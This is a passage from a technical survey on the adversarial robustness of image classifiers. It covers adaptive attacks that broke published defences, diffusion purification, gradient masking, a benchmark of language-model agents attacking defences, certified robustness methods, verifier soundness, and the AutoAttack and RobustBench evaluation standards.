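Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In the original tests, a network that combined it with adversarial training scored 80% under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network, a sign that the white-box attack was weak. BPDA later lowered the score to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a weak attack and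 so never learned to resist a strong one.

The paper that introduced random resizing dismissed an attack covering many more random choices as computationally impossible. Such an attack, using expectation over transformation (EOT), reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attempt counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a digit with the closest match an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. A perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged, but the real one altered them, so they tried a second attack using BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of images.

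### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this had made evaluations reliable. It took thirteen defences from three leading conferences, chosen to cover a range of ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

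One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps between many small plateaus, and the gradient describes only the plateau the image is on. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, it found adversarial examples seemingly by chance.

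They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, which smoothed out the plateaus. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy fell from the published 13.1% to 0%. For a version with adversarial training, it fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, so here too the added defence had made adversarial training worse.

"The Odds are Odd", another of the thirteen, tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and checking whether the logits change more than they would for an ordinary image. Standard attacks are easy to catch this way because the Carlini–Wagner attack stops just across the decision boundary, where noise can easily change the label, and PGD produces images with unusually high confidence.

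Tramèr and colleagues aimed for adversarial examples that look ordinary to the detector. They chose an unmodified image x_t from another class and used PGD to find an altered image x′ with nearly the same logits z:

$$\min_{x'}\ \big\|z(x')-z(x_t)\big\|_2^2$$

The original paper reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Against the new attack, the detector caught 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, and every image still fooled the classifier.

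Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences, and all but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked. No single attack would have defeated all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Purification by diffusion models

Diffusion purification became one of the most prominent defences after adversarial training. The defence first adds noise to the incoming image x:

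$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\;x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

Here ε is random noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise is meant to mask the adversarial perturbation so that the model restores a natural image without it. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), too little noise makes the gradient easier for an attacker to compute, while too much makes the model reconstruct the image inaccurately, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

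DiffPure, one of the first diffusion-based defences, is hard to test because it is random and has many steps. Computing a gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes more memory than most researchers have, so early tests used approximations. One of these, BPDA, works poorly here because its simplest form assumes that a defence leaves the image nearly unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this is true of simple filters and JPEG compression, but that diffusion models alter even clean images considerably.

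Later papers used stronger tests. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used 200 PGD steps with 20 random draws each. *ADBM* (2024) still found the existing adaptive tests insufficient and combined full gradients with many steps and draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker knowledge of the random noise and concluded that the defence depends on this randomness rather than on removing perturbations.

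Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, identified two further problems. One was that the gradient code in every earlier implementation contained errors. To save memory, such code stores the picture after each denoising step and recomputes everything else when it works backwards through the steps. In some implementations, rounding probably made the backward calculation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. Others averaged over too few random draws or ignored some of the ways the input affects the result.

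The other problem was that most tests purified each attacked image only once. Suppose an attacked image has a 10% chance of getting the wrong label each time it is purified. A single test will usually count it as robust, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already raised this risk, and its stricter test counts an image as broken if any of ten purifications fails. Kassis and colleagues added a rule that is fairer to the defender, in which the classifier labels several purified copies and takes a majority vote.

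The table shows the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Rule | Earlier result | With corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One purification | 62.1% | 48.0% |
| Any failure in ten counts | 36.9% | 17.2% |
| Majority vote of ten | not reported | 39.5% |

The drops are much larger than the sampling error, which is about three percentage points for the 256 images tested. Bad luck in the random draws does not explain the 17.2% either, because the same ten-purification rule left 89.1% accuracy on unmodified images. If the attack had used BPDA instead of exact gradients, DiffPure would have scored 72.3% under the majority vote.

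Kassis and colleagues also explain that purification fails because the diffusion model is itself a neural network, which an attack with correct gradients can steer into producing a picture that the classifier gets wrong. Supporters of purification had assumed that the model would pull any input back towards natural pictures.

The effect of faulty gradients was largest for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Standard software does not compute gradients through this guidance by default. Correcting this lowered accuracy on one network from the published 92.7% to 25.8% under a majority vote, and to 2.7% when any failure counted.

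Another attack in *DiffBreak* makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, which purification noise does not hide well. It reduced the robust accuracy of DiffPure and a related defence to between 0% and 3.1%, even under a majority vote. The attack limits a measure of visual similarity, not the ℓ∞ norm, so it does not refute claims of robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard purification methods also scored 0% against this attack, while the paper's new method did substantially better. That result comes from the new method's developers.

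### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) showed that combining several weak defences did not produce a significantly stronger one. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed another combination, "Ensemble everything everywhere", which needs no adversarial training. It makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds random noise, and feeds them into one network. Small classifiers attached to different layers each output logits, which are combined by a rule called CrossMax.

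CrossMax keeps a few layers from dominating the result. Suppose three layers give "cat" logits of 5, 4 and 1 and "dog" logits of 1, 2 and 9, because an attack has fooled only the third layer. The averages are 3.3 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", so averaging gives the wrong answer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit, which leaves 0, 0 and −8 for "cat" and −4, −2 and 0 for "dog". It then subtracts each class's highest score, which is zero for both classes here. Finally it takes a score from a fixed place in each class's ranking. With the middle score, "cat" wins by 0 to −2. (The released code uses the third highest score, from a larger number of layers.)

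The original paper reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. As further evidence of robustness, it described an attack with no limit on perturbation size that started from a blank image, targeted the class "cat", and produced cat-like features. Adversarially trained networks often behave this way, so the result suggested that the gradients were useful.

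Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence with its public code and measured 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They then checked for gradient masking by plotting the loss around an image. The plot had many sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they switched off the defence's randomness. They also altered the network so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of images, so it was too weak to support the claim of robustness.

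Their main step was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, attack that easier network, and test the resulting images on the real defence. The table shows how accuracy fell as they added further steps.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
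| Averaged over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from only 100 test images per dataset, but the 50-point fall on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be a sampling error. A separately developed attack by some of the same researchers reached 13.8% and 15.9%. Zhang and colleagues needed no new techniques, and in their view, breaking a defence now mostly means applying known methods thoroughly.

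The first version of the reply by Zhang and colleagues was wrong. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage limited the perturbation relative to the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the perturbations were up to ten times too large. Fort found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

### Gradient masking in TRADES

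Adversarial training is the main kind of defence that has held up without a proof of robustness, but it can also mask gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds.

| Run | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | Black-box Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
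| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network scores higher than the regular one on clean images and under PGD, but it is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. The black-box attack is also much more effective than PGD, which is one of the five warning signs of gradient masking. Researchers who choose between versions of a network by PGD score could therefore pick a masked one by mistake.

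How often this happened depended on the settings, including β, the weight that TRADES gives to stable answers. With β = 1, all runs were unstable. With β = 3, the share of unstable runs ranged from none to all, depending on the batch size and learning rate. With β = 6, no setting produced more than one unstable run in ten. This may explain why *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), which got equivalent results from PGD and AutoAttack on TRADES, found no sign of masking.

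Li and colleagues trace the problem to overfitting. In unstable runs, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on clean ones, meaning the training attack had started to make images easier for the network to classify. Some runs later recovered without intervention.

### Language-model agents as attackers

Re-evaluating a defence takes expert time, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could do it. In their benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, an agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must produce adversarial versions of the images within a fixed budget. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unmodified images.

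The team searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 distinct defences with public code. After a few hours of work on each, they could run the defences from only 46 papers, which gave 51 implementations. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. For comparison, the team added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be simple and easy to analyse.

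Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences, according to the paper's abstract (a caption gives 17%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defences (21%), so success on tidy exercises was a poor guide to success on research code.

The agent worked in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 real defences to process images in the required format and made 22 of them differentiable. A single gradient step worked on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. It never overcame obfuscated gradients, the problem that BPDA and EOT address. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

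A success on this benchmark does not definitively refute a defence, because the team sometimes simplified the defence or used settings that were not ideal. The models might also have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, although giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly help. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do much better.

### A new claim from 2026

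Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators. They used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, with 20 random draws per gradient, because the oscillators start in a random state. They also ran black-box and transfer attacks to look for gradient masking.

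The team ran all of these tests itself. The paper compares the result with 71.3% for DiffPure under the same kind of test. DiffPure's figure later fell to 39.5% under a majority vote, after Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients.

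## Proofs of robustness for individual images

A certificate guarantees that the model gives the same label, right or wrong, to every image within the budget. If the proofs are correct, a stronger attack cannot lower a defence's certified accuracy, although it can lower the robust accuracy years after publication, as happened to DiffPure.

A certificate gives no protection against an attacker who exceeds its perturbation budget. A sticker on a stop sign changes some pixels by far more than 8/255, so a guarantee for that budget no longer applies. The altered image may even have its own valid certificate for the wrong label, if the model gives the same wrong label to all the images close to it.

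### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation goes through a network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have. Consider an invented network with two pixel values, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, which an attacker can change by up to 0.1 each. A layer of two neurons computes h₁ and h₂, and the correct class leads the other class by m:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)\qquad m=h_1-2h_2-0.2$$

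| Quantity | Unmodified image | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| m | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The lower bound on m is 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the method cannot certify the image. But no permitted change makes the lead negative, since its true minimum is 0.1, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.6. With a budget of 0.05, the lower bound rises to 0.2 and the method can certify the image.

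### Tighter bounds and complete verifiers

A linear relaxation is more accurate because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the pixels. In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and in that range h₂ is never above the straight line 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Since h₁ is always x₁ + x₂ here, the lead satisfies

$$m\ \ge\ (x_1+x_2)-1.5\,(x_1-x_2+0.1)-0.2\ =\ 2.5x_2-0.5x_1-0.35$$

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, where it is 0.1. This proves that the image is robust. In this small example the bound equals the true minimum, but in larger networks the bound is usually lower.

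A complete verifier always finds the right answer given enough time. It splits the problem into cases according to whether each neuron is on or off, because the network is exactly linear within each case. Here only h₂ can switch, so there are two cases. With 50 such neurons there could be 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵.

Modern verifiers avoid most of this work by computing linear bounds first and splitting only the cases that the bounds leave undecided. α,β-CROWN does this on graphics processors and also adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the bounds. It won the annual verification competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

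Even so, networks trained only against attacks are very hard to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on adversarially trained networks with only seven layers. It verified none of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. Ten images are too few to show that the certified accuracy is zero, but a full test at this speed would take months.

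They then used each network as a teacher for a student network with the same design. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on attacked images, while another term in its loss penalised poor interval bounds. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 0 of 10 images |
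| Student | 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 0 of 10 images |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

At 8/255, the student loses 20 points of clean accuracy but only 5 points under attack, and the verifier can prove robustness for nearly every image that AutoAttack fails to break. Training works better with the loose interval bounds than with tighter relaxations. Melis and colleagues cite research that attributes this to tighter bounds making the loss harder to minimise.

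### Certified accuracy compared with attack-based scores

Progress at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 has been slow. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, plain interval training had a certified accuracy of 35.3% at this budget, only half a point below their new method, which led by nine points at 2/255. The best result in the comparison at 8/255 was 40.4%, from SortNet, a specialised network whose output can change no more than its input does.

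RobustBench lists one older model with a proof, a five-layer network with a certified accuracy of 32.24%. It classifies 44.73% of unmodified images correctly, while the leaderboard's top model scores 73.71% under attack. AutoAttack lowers the five-layer network's accuracy to 32.64%, so a less cautious proof could raise its certified accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The network is therefore less robust than the top model appears to be, although nobody has proved how robust the top model is.

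### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network's layers altogether. They add random noise to many copies of an image, let an ordinary classifier f label each copy, and return the most common label. In principle, this smoothed classifier g is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

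where η is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ in every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The label of g then cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. Suppose σ is 0.5, "cat" has a probability of 0.9 and no other class has more than 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

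In the proof, the worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's perturbation, because it loses the most votes when the image moves. Even then, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves "cat" with a probability of 0.61. At a length of 0.64, the probability falls to one half and the guarantee ends. The formula needs no assumptions about f, and Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone.

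An ℓ2 certificate is much weaker when converted to the ℓ∞ norm. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by the same amount, a radius of 0.64 allows a change of 0.64/√3,072 per value, which is just under 3/255. Covering 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74, and with σ = 0.5 "cat" would need a probability of about 99.97%. For a 224×224 ImageNet photograph, a radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to a third of a brightness level.

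### Sampling and confidence

The method must estimate the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on its probability, p_A. They set the bound so that the certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If this bound is not above one half, the method abstains. Otherwise, it assumes a single rival class could receive all the remaining probability.

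If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "cat", the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius falls only from 0.64 to 0.63. With 90 votes out of 100, the radius would be about 0.38. Because the method relies on sampling, it cannot certify a radius of more than about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label.

Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Labelling an image without certifying it needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the method abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can try to split the vote so that the classifier abstains more often.

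A larger σ adds more noise, which can give larger radii but also hides details that the classifier needs. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier at a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and a clean accuracy of 67%. For the best classifier at a radius of 3, these figures were 12% and 44%.

### Removing the noise before the vote

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead used a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before classification. They matched the smoothing noise to a step of the diffusion process by choosing α so that

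$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

For σ = 0.5, this gives α = 0.8 if both models use the same brightness scale. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in one pass instead of removing the noise over many steps. This saves a lot of computation when there are 100,000 copies, and it also gave higher accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest that repeated denoising adds new noise at each step and so loses information about the original image.

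DiffPure cleans images in a similar way but has no certificate. Diffusion denoised smoothing treats the cleaning step and the classifier together as f, and the radius formula holds for any f. Even an attacker who fools the classifier on individual noisy copies therefore cannot change the true majority label within the radius.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, noticed that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately, so the cleaned image differs from the original. They searched for noise that made this error most harmful to the classifier and trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table shows certified accuracies at several ℓ2 radii.

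| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (2019) | 43% | 22% | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| With diffusion denoiser (2022) | 65.5% | 35.5% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| With denoiser and harmful noise in training (2025) | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 64% | 29% |

The 2025 ImageNet results come from only 100 images, so they have a sampling error of more than four points. The three-point lead at a radius of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of progress, but the gain at a radius of 3 is much clearer. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 classifier was larger and its training included outside data. When Hedayatnia and colleagues compared the two methods on the same smaller network, their method was 5.8 points better at a radius of 0.5 and 3.8 points better at 1.0.

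All of these CIFAR-10 scores are well below the 87.3% that the best model reaches when tested with attacks at a radius of 0.5. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so part of the gap may exist because the certificates understate robustness.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

Some networks are designed so that certifying an image takes one pass through the network and no random sampling. No layer increases the ℓ2 distance between any two inputs, so the vector of logits cannot move further than the image does. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 2 higher than the next highest. That lead can shrink by at most √2 per unit of ℓ2 change to the image, so no perturbation shorter than 2/√2, or about 1.41, can change the label.

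Such networks used to do poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled them up to billions of parameters and reports higher certified accuracies than earlier such networks, by 3% at a radius of 36/255 and 8% at a radius of 1. Accuracy was still rising as the networks got deeper or wider.

More training data also helps. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of these networks, reports that adding generated images raised certified accuracy by up to 8% in some cases. It also cites a CIFAR-10 experiment in which doubling the training set added about 5%. If that pattern continues, each further gain of about 5% will require doubling the training set again.

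### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Soundness is hard to test because nobody knows the right answer for difficult images on which every attack fails. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in a set of vision transformer problems. The organisers later found the result unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

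Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of tests for verifiers where the correct answers are known. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular points near the edge of the budget while resisting attacks elsewhere. They kept only the adversarial examples that neither AutoAttack nor PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, could find, which left 206. Any verifier that claims to prove robustness in one of these cases must be wrong.

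Three well-known verifiers gave false proofs for some networks. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so for networks with average pooling, a layer that averages small blocks of values. In one setting, each gave false proofs for all nine cases. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs in 29 of 30 cases across one convolutional network and two vision transformers. On most other networks, the verifiers made no false claims.

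Zhou and colleagues traced the pooling error to auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use. When neighbouring blocks overlapped, the library gave wrong bounds without a warning, because its code was written only for blocks that don't overlap. The developers have since fixed this error. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

A software error of this kind can invalidate every certificate for one type of network while leaving others correct. Agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share the faulty code. Attacks are a useful check because a single adversarial example within the budget refutes a certificate, but the hidden examples show that a false proof can survive very strong attacks. Only some verifiers produce a proof that a separate program can check.

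The competition now tests directly whether verifiers wrongly claim that a network is robust. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of SoundnessBench in which every case had an adversarial example. Under the 2026 rules, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

Rounding errors are harder to eliminate. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round each result, and the rounding can depend on the software and hardware. Ladner and colleagues specified which software versions to use for checking adversarial examples and created a separate category for those that miss the required output by no more than 0.0001. They acknowledge that the way a computer runs the network can still affect whether an example very close to the decision boundary counts as valid.

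## Standardised testing: AutoAttack and the RobustBench record

Verifiers cannot yet handle the largest robust networks, so researchers compare those networks by attacking them. The comparison means little if each team chooses its own attack, because a team can easily test its own defence too weakly. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack, a fixed test that runs with the same settings on every model. Croce and Hein present it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

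### A step size that adjusts itself

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that need no hand-picked step size. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so a longer run hardly helps. Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows.

With a budget of 8/255, APGD first moves each pixel value by 16 brightness levels, twice the budget, then projects it back into the permitted range. Each later move also includes a quarter of the previous move. The user chooses only the number of steps. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It does the same if the step size was not halved at the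 last check and the highest loss has not improved since.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It lowered average robust accuracy only slightly, from 54.8% under the best ordinary version to 54.0%. Changing the loss had a larger effect, lowering the average to 48.5%.

### The DLR loss

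The gradient of cross-entropy can vanish when a network's logits are large, as it did with defensive distillation. This gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, and no weight is larger than the total probability of the wrong classes, which large logits can make almost zero.

Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

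Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. If a picture of a cat has logits of 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for truck, the DLR loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1), or −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes neither the predicted label nor this ratio.

| Logits | Total probability of the wrong classes | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
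| 6, 4, 1 | 0.12 | −0.4 |
| 60, 40, 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.4 |
| 600, 400, 100 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | −0.4 |

The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier predicts the correct class and becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest logit. For example, if an attack changes the logits to 5 for the correct class and 6 and 1 for the others, the loss is −(5 − 6)/(6 − 1), or 0.2.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the loss, which replaces the highest wrong logit with the logit of a chosen class. Its denominator subtracts the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits instead of the third-highest alone. Otherwise, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the target had the third-highest logit, and the gradient would be zero.

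An attack's choice of loss can greatly change a network's measured robustness. One CIFAR-10 network from 2019 classified 81.3% of unmodified images correctly. Its accuracy fell only to 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy, because almost every number in the gradient was zero, but it fell to 41.2% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss.

### Four attacks in a row

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in this order:

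1. APGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps towards any wrong class.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of those nine classes. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat.
4. Square Attack changes random square areas of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the model's outputs, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

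Each attack runs only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break. One adversarial example is enough to count the model as wrong on an image, so attacking that image again would take time without changing the score.

The documentation for the RobustBench software, by Croce and colleagues, gives an example that uses only the two APGD attacks. Before the attacks, the network classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. The cross-entropy attack caused it to misclassify 19 of the 46, and the DLR attack caused it to misclassify one of the remaining 27. The network therefore still classified 26 of the 50 images (52%) correctly, compared with 58% under ordinary PGD.

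Of all 10,000 test images, the same network still classified 6,174 correctly after the cross-entropy attack alone, 5,954 after the targeted DLR attack alone, and 5,953 after all four attacks. FAB and Square Attack therefore broke at most one image that the APGD attacks had missed. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* likewise found in 2026 that FAB and Square Attack added nothing on its adversarially trained networks. The value of these two attacks is in testing defences on which APGD fails.

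### The 2020 re-test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, most of them from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the other model, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and needed much more computation.

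The AutoAttack paper also reports nine tests on randomised defences, which averaged each APGD gradient over 20 random draws. Accuracy fell below the published figure in all nine, and by more than 10 percentage points in seven.

The table shows five of the deterministic CIFAR-10 models. Each of the middle columns gives the accuracy when that attack runs alone.

| Defence | Original paper | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
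|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Training with unlabelled images | 62.5% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

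The first two defences lost only about three points. Adversarial interpolation training had a reported lead of more than 20 points over PGD training but turned out to be less robust. On k-Winners-Take-All, Square Attack worked best and FAB broke no images. Square Attack did badly on the last model, which the gradient attacks broke almost completely. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable, since it was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while the cross-entropy attack was as much as 89 points behind.

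### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench grew out of a list of AutoAttack results. Croce and colleagues restrict it to classifiers that a standard set of attacks can test fairly:

- The gradient with respect to the image must in general not be zero. This excludes thermometer encoding, for example.
- The same image must always produce the same output. This excludes random resizing and diffusion purification.
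- The classifier must not solve an optimisation problem each time it labels an image, as Defense-GAN does when it searches for the closest generated picture.

Each defence that breaks these rules needs its own attack, which a standard test cannot supply. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and plan to lift them if reliable standard tests appear. The oscillator network for which Habibi and colleagues claim 76.6% would not currently qualify, because it starts in a random state.

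Researchers who submit a model to RobustBench must have a public paper describing the method and share the trained weights, at least privately. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark its score as unverified.

Other researchers can submit stronger attacks on any model. The leaderboard lists each model's AutoAttack score alongside its "best known robust accuracy", the lowest score from any accepted evaluation, and ranks models by the latter.

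AutoAttack also warns of possible gradient masking if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. A k-Winners-Take-All model led to this rule. Restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once lowered that model's accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

### MeanSparse and the "best known" column

MeanSparse, a method from 2024, takes an adversarially trained network and adds a step that replaces internal values close to their average with that average. If the average is 0.5 and the step flattens everything between 0.4 and 0.6, a value of 0.55 becomes 0.5. Changing that value slightly doesn't change the result, so the gradient through it is zero. Values outside this range still have useful gradients, so the network as a whole can meet RobustBench's first rule.

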